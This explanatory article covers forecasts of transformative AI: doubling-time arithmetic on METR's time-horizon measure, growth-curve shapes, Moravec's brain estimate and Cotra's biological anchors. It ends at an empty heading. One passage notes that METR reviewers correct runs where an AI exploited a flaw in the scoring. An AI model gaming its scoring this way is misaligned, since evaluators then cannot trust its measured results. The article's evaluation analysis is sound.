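# How Forecasts of Transformative AI Depend on the Assumed Speed of Progress

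## How a growth rate becomes a date

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasters estimate when it will arrive by surveying researchers, pooling predictions and extending measured trends, and most of their dates have been getting earlier for several years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives an example from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The platform's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

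Forecasts still differ by decades, partly because forecasters choose different milestones and partly because they assume different speeds of progress. Many forecasts include the same short calculation of when a growing quantity will reach a level that matters, given an assumed growth rate.

### The waiting-time formula

A trend forecast needs three inputs: where AI stands now, how fast it improves, and what level counts as the milestone. The rate usually takes the form of a doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. After one doubling the quantity stands at twice its present level, after two at four times, after *n* at 2ⁿ times. The number of doublings still to come is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between target and present level, and the wait is that number times the length of one doubling:

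$$\text{waiting time} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target}}{\text{present level}}\right)$$

Errors in the three inputs affect the date very differently. The present level and the target are inside the logarithm, so getting either wrong by a factor of two shifts the date by one doubling time. The doubling time multiplies the logarithm, so getting it wrong by a factor of two makes the whole wait wrong by the same factor, which is a larger error in years for more distant milestones.

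### A worked example

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, publishes a measure that suits the formula. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's time horizon as the length of task, in human experts' working time, at which the AI has a given predicted chance of success, usually 50%. The horizon describes how hard the task is; the AI itself often finishes several times faster than a person would. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave Claude Opus 4.5, a model that the company Anthropic had released the previous November, a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes. (METR corrected an error in its fitting that March, so the figure serves here as an illustration.)

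Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and chose one month of work, about 167 hours, as a target for two reasons. The first is an argument from the researcher Richard Ngo that an AI that beat most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would also beat them at writing large applications, founding start-ups and making scientific discoveries. The second is that new employees finish settling in and start to be worth their pay after about a month. A more demanding target is 2,000 hours, roughly a work-year.

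A work-month of 167 hours is about 31 times the starting level of 5.33 hours, which is about five doublings (log₂ 31 ≈ 5.0). At METR's long-run rate since 2019, one doubling every seven months, five doublings take 35 months. At METR's faster rate for models released since 2023, one doubling every 131 days, they take 21 months. The dates in the table are counted from the model's release.

| Target | Doublings needed | At 7 months each | At 131 days each |
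|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 h) | 5.0 | 35 months (October 2028) | 21 months (September 2027) |
| One work-year (2,000 h) | 8.6 | 60 months (November 2030) | 37 months (December 2028) |

Lengthening the target twelvefold, from a month to a year, adds a little over two years to the forecast at the slower rate and a little over one at the faster rate. The choice of rate matters about as much, and it depends on which models the forecaster includes in the trend. METR also gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 only, which would put the work-year milestone 25 months out, in December 2027. The dates for this milestone therefore span three years, depending on which of the three starting points is used for the trend.

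The starting level is uncertain too. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of more than four, but at the seven-month rate this shifts the work-month by only 15 months, from 41 months away to 26. The date also depends on whether the forecaster starts from the newest model or from the trend line. Kwa and colleagues extended the line in March 2025 and put the work-month in mid-2029. Opus 4.5 scored above the line, so starting from it brings the date forward by more than half a year at the same assumed speed.

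Neither target lies within the range METR can measure well. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and a work-year is 125 times that long.

### Exponential, superexponential and logistic growth

The formula assumes exponential growth, meaning growth with a constant doubling time. Growth is superexponential if the doubling time shrinks. Suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before: seven months, then 6.3, then 5.67 and so on. The time needed for *n* doublings is then the sum of a geometric series:

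$$7 + 7(0.9) + 7(0.9)^2 + \dots = 70\,(1 - 0.9^n)\ \text{months}$$

With *n* at 8.6, the time horizon reaches one work-year after about 42 months instead of 60. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the sum approaches 70 months without passing it. The formula therefore fits infinitely many doublings into less than six years and gives an infinite time horizon at month 70, in September 2031.

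The infinity follows from the assumption that each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last. Under that rule, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, whatever is doubling. If the percentage is 5, the horizon becomes infinite at month 140; if it is 15, at month 47. The date of the work-year horizon changes far less, to 50 and 35 months. A different rule removes the infinity. If the second doubling takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter, and so on, growth is even faster at first and the horizon reaches a work-year in under 20 months. But the total time for the doublings has no upper limit, so the horizon stays finite at every date. A few years of measurements can suggest that doublings are getting shorter, but cannot establish which rule they will follow thirty doublings later, and whether the horizon ever becomes infinite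 depends on that rule.

There are also physical reasons for doubt. Under the 10% rule, the hundredth doubling would take about nine minutes, and people or AI systems would have to build and train a better AI in that time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines what happens if each round of AI improving AI has some minimum length. If every round brings the same proportional gain, growth then settles into a new exponential that is faster than the old one but doesn't become infinite at a finite date.

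Kwa and colleagues note that a future AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon. Because the horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, such an AGI would need at least an even chance of success on tasks of any length, but not unlimited intelligence. This is a reason to expect the horizon trend to steepen at some point, though it doesn't indicate when.

Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve. It is nearly exponential at first, then slows as the quantity approaches a ceiling. In the next table, all three curves start at 5.3 hours and take about seven months to double for the first time. The logistic curve's ceiling of 1,000 hours is arbitrary.

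| Months after start | Exponential | Superexponential (10% rule) | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 17 h | 18 h | 17 h |
| 24 | 57 h | 84 h | 55 h |
| 36 | 188 h | 617 h | 159 h |
| 48 | 618 h | 10,800 h | 383 h |
| 60 | 2,030 h | 1.9 million h | 671 h |

After a year the three curves differ by about 6%, far less than the uncertainty in METR's figure for a single model. After five years the curve with a constant doubling time has reached the work-year, the one with a shrinking doubling time passed it long ago, and the one with a ceiling never will. The curves look alike early on because the shrinking doubling time and the ceiling have so far had only a small effect compared with the growth all three share.

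Data can rule out some growth curves. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that, like the 10% rule, reaches infinity on a fixed date). It rejects a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because it has seen no slowdown. It adds that when the data cover only the early part of a logistic curve, small differences in them produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a fair reason not to publish an estimate, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

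Growth can also change shape over time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sketches a sequence: exponential growth at the speed of human research, superexponential growth as AI takes over the research and shortens each round, faster exponential growth at machine speed, and then a levelling-off. A forecaster could not tell from first-phase data alone when the second phase begins. Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it may have already begun. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. That date depends on the assumption that the acceleration compounds, which is a claim about the shape of the curve.

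### What the forecasts count

Time horizon is one of several units in use, and "AI is improving at a constant rate" means something different in each.

The oldest measure is the benchmark score, the percentage of a fixed set of test questions that an AI answers correctly. A score of 5% can double only a little more than four times before it reaches the maximum of 100%, so every benchmark curve eventually flattens, even if the AI keeps improving.

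Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train an AI multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach a given capability with less computation. Predicting an AI's ability from effective compute requires a further assumption. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for instance, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

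The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its points have no everyday meaning, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe as a trade-off of combining so many tests. An AI at 160 is not in any sense twice as able as one at 80. Progress is measured in points per year, so the waiting time for a target score is the number of points remaining divided by the number gained each year.

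Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work, so 2x means the same work takes half the time. METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Claude Opus 4.6. This 1.8x speed-up is relative to working with the older model, not to working without AI.

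A steady rate in one of these units is steady in another only if the conversion between them is steady too, and Nguyen and Fithian show a case where it is not. They reanalysed how 26 AIs performed on METR's 228 tasks. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need for it. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, and found it almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. A series of AIs that improved at an even pace would show a spurt in its horizon and then a slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend METR observed, but they see no reason in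 principle why the straight-line relationship should hold for tasks longer than the current ones, which go up to about 30 hours. Both targets in the worked example are longer than that.

Converting horizon to uplift is harder still, because it requires knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and coding by hand, as METR (2026) explained in a January note. If checking takes half as long as doing the job oneself, uplift cannot exceed 2x, however long the horizon grows.

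### Better at tests, better at work, a changed society

Even a correct forecast of when AI will reach a 2,000-hour horizon would only predict a test result. Forecasts often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that AI is getting better at tests, that it will surpass people at most work, and that it will transform society.

The first is the easiest to establish, and the trends above are about it. On the second, METR itself warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from people new to the task, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work by a new hire than by an experienced employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including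 the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from ECI scores, at 80% reliability, with the length of task that AI handles inside OpenAI and Google, according to those companies' own data. The estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. Some of that difference may be error in converting units, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend predict, and a fixed conversion error would not explain a difference in growth.

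"Surpassing people" also needs a definition. Sarma and colleagues list several, including AI that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches or exceeds the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecaster can expect the second to arrive years after the first.

The third claim depends on what people and institutions do with the technology. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. In a 2023 survey they cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. Wording probably accounts for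 part of this 69-year gap, since changes of framing alone shifted answers by ten to fifteen years. Still, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

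## Forecasts from computing power: from Moravec to biological anchors

The first published dates for human-level AI were mostly based on impressions rather than measured trends. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The quotation is usually dated to Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, but Luke Muehlhauser, who tracked down the originals of many early predictions for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The technical prediction was wrong, but Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* that Simon's claim is milder in context. Simon expected people to still have jobs because they would keep a comparative advantage in, for example, rough manual work and face-to-face services.

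Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". People also attribute to Minsky the much bolder prediction that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. It comes from Darrach (1970), *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, and Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser gives some reasons to believe the denial. A researcher who had hosted Darrach said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context, and the article calls Alan Turing "Ronald". The 1967 prediction is more safely attributed to Minsky, and it had also failed a generation later.

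Many of their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

### The record of past predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single year and tested two old jokes about the field. They found little support for the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before they die, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy. They found more support for the joke that AI is always about 20 years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 that had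 already failed showed a similar pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this result came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had apparently read as "expert" actually recorded how each forecaster had arrived at the date. As a result, several people, including Hans Moravec, were counted in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by profession. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers.

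Grace's group, AI Impacts, also cleaned the data. It removed duplicates, survey results and entries whose collection seemed biased, and added some missing predictions, which left 65. The median predicted year stayed at 2030. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median for predictions since 2000 is 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. Predictions do differ by profession, though perhaps only because optimists are more likely to take up AGI research. AI Impacts concludes that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds of prediction but may still be fairly informative.

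One of Armstrong and Sotala's criticisms doesn't depend on the faulty column. Many forecasters argue that AI will arrive when computers match some property of the brain, such as its operations per second. That follows only if AI needs no new ideas, and the forecasters often give no argument for this assumption.

### Moravec's brain estimate

Moravec, a roboticist, made an argument of this kind in the book *Mind Children* (1988). It starts from the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. Computer programs that detect edges and motion as the retina does would need about a billion operations per second to keep up with it. That was the power of a Cray 2, then one of the world's leading supercomputers, according to Moravec's essay *The Universal Robot*. Moravec scaled this figure up by the number of neurons to get ten trillion operations per second for the whole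 brain. Extending the historical fall in computing costs, *Mind Children* predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that level before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

The hardware extrapolation held up well. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than ten trillion operations per second.

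Moravec's earlier dates, listed in the same account, show how much the forecast depended on money. In 1974 Moravec thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match the brain's power in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By 1998 the date had moved to about 2030, some 45 years later than the first forecast. Part of the delay came from Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, which rose from one trillion to 100 trillion operations per second. Moravec's 1974 chart had the cost of transistors falling a hundredfold every decade, so this increase added ten years. The rest came mostly from the budget. Once it was clear that nobody would pay for such a project, Moravec based the forecasts on cheaper and cheaper machines, ending with the $1,000 computer. Cutting the budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000 reduces it by a factor of a few million, which adds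 a little over thirty years at the same rate.

Moravec's assumption that intelligence would come soon after the hardware proved wrong. He had expected powerful computers to serve as a platform for evolving the algorithms. In 2004 several supercomputers had the power of a brain by the 1988 estimate, but none had anything like a human mind. Moravec notes that they were not available for robotics, where vehicles ran on about a billion operations per second, roughly the power of a guppy's brain. He had already separated the two dates in *Rise of the Robots* (1999), which forecasts that robots will begin to rival human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after the cheap hardware arrives.

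The estimate also covered only running a mind, and training one takes far more computation. Training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10²³ operations. A machine performing ten trillion operations per second would have needed about 300 years to do this.

### The biological anchors report

The best-known forecast of the early 2020s, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), centres on training. Cotra, then working at Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative model", a single model that, run in many copies, would amount to transformative AI. Cotra estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, then projected when someone could pay for it.

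Nobody knew the first number, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. There are several ways to count that computation, each called a "biological anchor". The figures in the table come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | What training is assumed to take | Operations (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
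| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with the brain's processing power and as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
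| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The "horizon" is roughly how much experience a model needs before its developers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. When that takes years rather than seconds, a given amount of training data contains far fewer lessons. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty.

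The two extreme anchors, lifetime and evolution, got little weight. If a lifetime's worth of computation were enough, AI systems as large as AlphaStar, a 2019 program that played the video game StarCraft II, would have had a substantial chance of already being transformative. The evolution anchor assumes that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm. The medians of the two anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion.

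Cotra then used three rates to turn the requirement into a date. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold fall. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Combining these rates with the requirement gave a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

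### Changing one rate

A simplified version of the model gives nearly the same median. Take GPT-3's 10²³ operations as the level in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor, where the middle of Cotra's distribution falls, as the target. The target is 3 × 10¹¹ times the starting level, or about 38 doublings away. Cheaper hardware adds 0.4 doublings per year, better algorithms another 0.4 and higher spending 0.5:

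$$\frac{38.1}{0.4+0.4+0.5} \approx 29\ \text{years}$$

That gives a date of 2049. The calculation leaves out the rapid growth in spending before 2025 and the later ceilings, which would move the date in opposite directions. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Change | Date |
|---|---|
| None | 2049 |
| Hardware prices halve every 15 months instead of every 30 | 2042 |
| Spending doubles every year instead of every two years | 2041 |
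| Better algorithms multiply effective compute by 3 each year instead of 1.3 | 2035 |
| Training needs a thousandth of the computation | 2042 |

Faster algorithmic progress alone brings the date forward by 14 years. To get the same effect by changing the anchors, one would have to lower the compute requirement by a factor of about 300,000. Faster progress also makes the choice of anchor less important. The lifetime and evolution anchors give dates 33 years apart at Cotra's rates (2033 and 2066), but only 17 years apart with faster algorithmic progress (2027 and 2044).

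*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (February 2022) cites Cotra as saying that most of the work went into the computation requirement and relatively little into the three growth rates.

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran Cotra's model with rates taken from superforecasters' answers in a 2022 tournament on existential risks. Superforecasters are people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the model then gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Asked directly, the median superforecaster gave 3.75%. The superforecasters evidently didn't believe that affordable computation would be enough, or didn't accept Cotra's estimate of how much transformative AI would need.

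### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, which includes Moravec's forecast among its examples. Yudkowsky argued that the amount of computation the brain uses is a poor guide to how much an AI will need, because the AI will work differently. A new method could also make the calculation irrelevant, and a growth rate for "algorithmic progress" wouldn't capture such a change. He added that people have sometimes predicted a technology but almost never when it would arrive, even two years ahead.

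Yudkowsky nevertheless expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He argued that if current methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to look for better ones and would probably find them. A forecast based only on current methods was therefore likely to be too late.

Open Philanthropy responded to the comparison with Moravec. According to *Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review of the dispute, Open Philanthropy's report tried to show that the same method would also have pointed to around 2050 if applied years earlier. If so, the date was not simply staying thirty years ahead of the forecaster.

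Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, conceded most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised, but argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method was still useful because it limits the range of plausible dates. Training one enormous model is a brute-force route to transformative AI, and a cleverer route could only be quicker, so the date when such training becomes affordable is a soft upper limit. This is a good defence of 2050 as a late date, but it doesn't justify the report's estimate of only an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030.

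### Revisions and retrospectives

Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. Her reasons included a lower bar for transformative AI, which now meant AI that could automate AI research, and more confidence that training with short horizons might be enough. In 2023 Tom Davidson published an extended model in which AI speeds up AI research, and this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

In 2025, with five years of data available, John Crox compared the rates assumed in both models with Epoch AI's measurements and projections. The blogger Scott Alexander used that comparison in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computation, and so had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres, but they had left out the lengthening of training runs. By far the largest error was in algorithmic progress,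 which Cotra had put at about 30% per year and Epoch put at 200%, or a factor of three. Combined with 3.6 times more computation each year, Epoch's rate made effective compute grow 10.7-fold annually. Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when run with Epoch's numbers.

Cotra had warned that this input had received the least attention of the model's four main components. The estimate relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation image-recognition programs needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, and found that the amount had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not on a capability that nobody has built. In the simplified model, a halving time of 16 months would have given 2043, so Cotra's adjustment accounts for six of the 14 years and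 the choice of evidence accounts for the other eight. Alexander explains that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task with little left to gain.

Two earlier critics had nearly found the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model was a wrapper around Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, and mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra. Hobbhahn also objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for its rates instead of ranges. That objection explains how a report with such a wide spread of anchors could still give less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now consider likely.

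Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's objection was partly right. The new paradigm has not appeared, and progress has mostly followed the measured trends, as Cotra assumed, but Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late. A less charitable explanation for the error than one bad estimate is that forecasters may adjust uncertain inputs until the answer looks respectable, and a median of 2030 would not have looked respectable in 2020. If so, a better figure for algorithms would only have led them to change another input to compensate. The published model cannot show whether this happened.

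At the rate Epoch measured, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor around 2025 without a new industrial revolution, though Cotra had given that anchor only 5% weight. At the same rate, it would reach the medium-horizon anchor in about 2031. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s. But so far the corrected model has only matched current opinion. The date it predicts has not arrived, and being right about hardware is not enough to confirm it, since Moravec's forecast was also right about hardware.

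## METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete

Forecasts based on computing power require a guess about how much of it a given ability takes. Many forecasts since 2025 avoid that guess by starting from METR's time horizon, which measures what AI systems can do. But the time horizon is a statistical estimate, and its growth rate depends on METR's choice of tasks and on the curve a forecaster fits to the results.

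### From tasks to a horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the answer. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours.

METR first has people attempt the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and pays them extra for speed or success. According to Nguyen and Fithian, a typical task gets about four attempts. METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken in only the successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the length is two hours.

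The AI then attempts each task six times, with software that lets it run programs and use other tools. Reviewers look for runs in which it won points by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct those scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that gives the AI's probability of success, *p*, on a task of length *t*:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

The fit finds two numbers for each AI. One is *h*, the 50% horizon: when *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero, which makes *p* exactly one half. The other is β, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. An imaginary AI with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6 would have these chances:

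| Task length | 15 min | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

At the 80% horizon, *p* is 0.8 and the left-hand side is ln 4, or about 1.39. The task must therefore be 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than two hours, so it is about 24 minutes long. METR's first figures for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, were similar, at 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon.

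A lower β widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, and this can change which AI looks better. On METR's first suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But its 80% horizon was slightly shorter than Codex-Max's, at 27 minutes compared with 32.

When an AI has a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length, it tends to succeed consistently at some and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance at each. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%. Repeating a task therefore adds little information,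 and estimating the horizon precisely requires many different tasks near the AI's limit.

### How the slope has moved

METR plots the horizons of leading AIs against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The slope gives the horizon's doubling time, which was about seven months for 2019 to 2025 in the original paper of March 2025. In January 2026 METR replaced its first suite of 170 tasks with version 1.1, which has 228, and recalculated the doubling time. The brackets give METR's 95% intervals.

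| Models released | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks because METR reused the old scores for the models from before 2023.

In the middle row, the doubling time fell by a fifth, although the two sets of models were mostly the same. The measured horizons of two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% on the new suite, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, which made the trend line steeper. METR had also changed its testing software, but this explains little of the difference. On the old tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty,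 which is natural when tasks are added without a rigid rule for choosing them.

The difference between the old and new rates is substantial for a forecast. The length of task AI can complete must double five times to go from Opus 4.5's level to a work-month, which takes 27 months at the old rate and less than 22 at the new one.

The mix of tasks also affects individual scores. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by the LessWrong user shash42, points out that only 14 tasks then lay in the range that determined the leading models' horizons, so one or two extra successes could raise a horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, which test skills that AI companies specifically train their models on. The post argues that if the suite contains mainly what companies are working on hardest, the trend will overstate progress elsewhere.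 It doesn't accuse the companies of trying to improve their METR scores.

### Long tasks and the 16-hour ceiling

Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first suite, but METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 and uses estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in the whole suite use an expert's estimate instead of measured times.

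ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much these weak timings matter. METR treats each human time as exact, whereas ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty through to the horizons and doubling times, allowing for small numbers of attempts and for tasks that nobody completed. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less robust. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

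The slope is more robust because an error that changes all human times by the same proportion also changes every horizon by the same proportion, which shifts the line up or down without changing its steepness. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can alter the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people, and the public data cannot rule this out. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for an ordinary expert, so the newest AIs' horizons would be too low and the true trend would be steeper than the published one.

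The suite also has an upper limit. Once an AI solves most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is at or beyond the edge of the data, and the estimate depends on a handful of failures. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It added the model to the chart in May 2026 and issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours at the same time.

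Small decisions in the analysis have larger effects near the ceiling. The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 concerned regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme parameter values. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less (METR, 2026).

METR has since also relied on other evidence. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgement mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic.

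On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new suite of much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the shortage of measured times has become worse as the tasks have become longer.

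These figures allow a rough check of the rates in the table. GPT-6 Astra dates from September 2026, about ten months after Opus 4.5. Ten months of growth from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours gives about 14 hours if task length doubles every seven months, 27 hours if it doubles every 131 days, and 57 hours if it doubles every 89 days. A 40-hour work week falls between the last two. Doubling every seven months, the long-run rate since 2019, would have been much too slow for 2026, though this comparison combines results from two different task suites.

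### Whether the curve is levelling off

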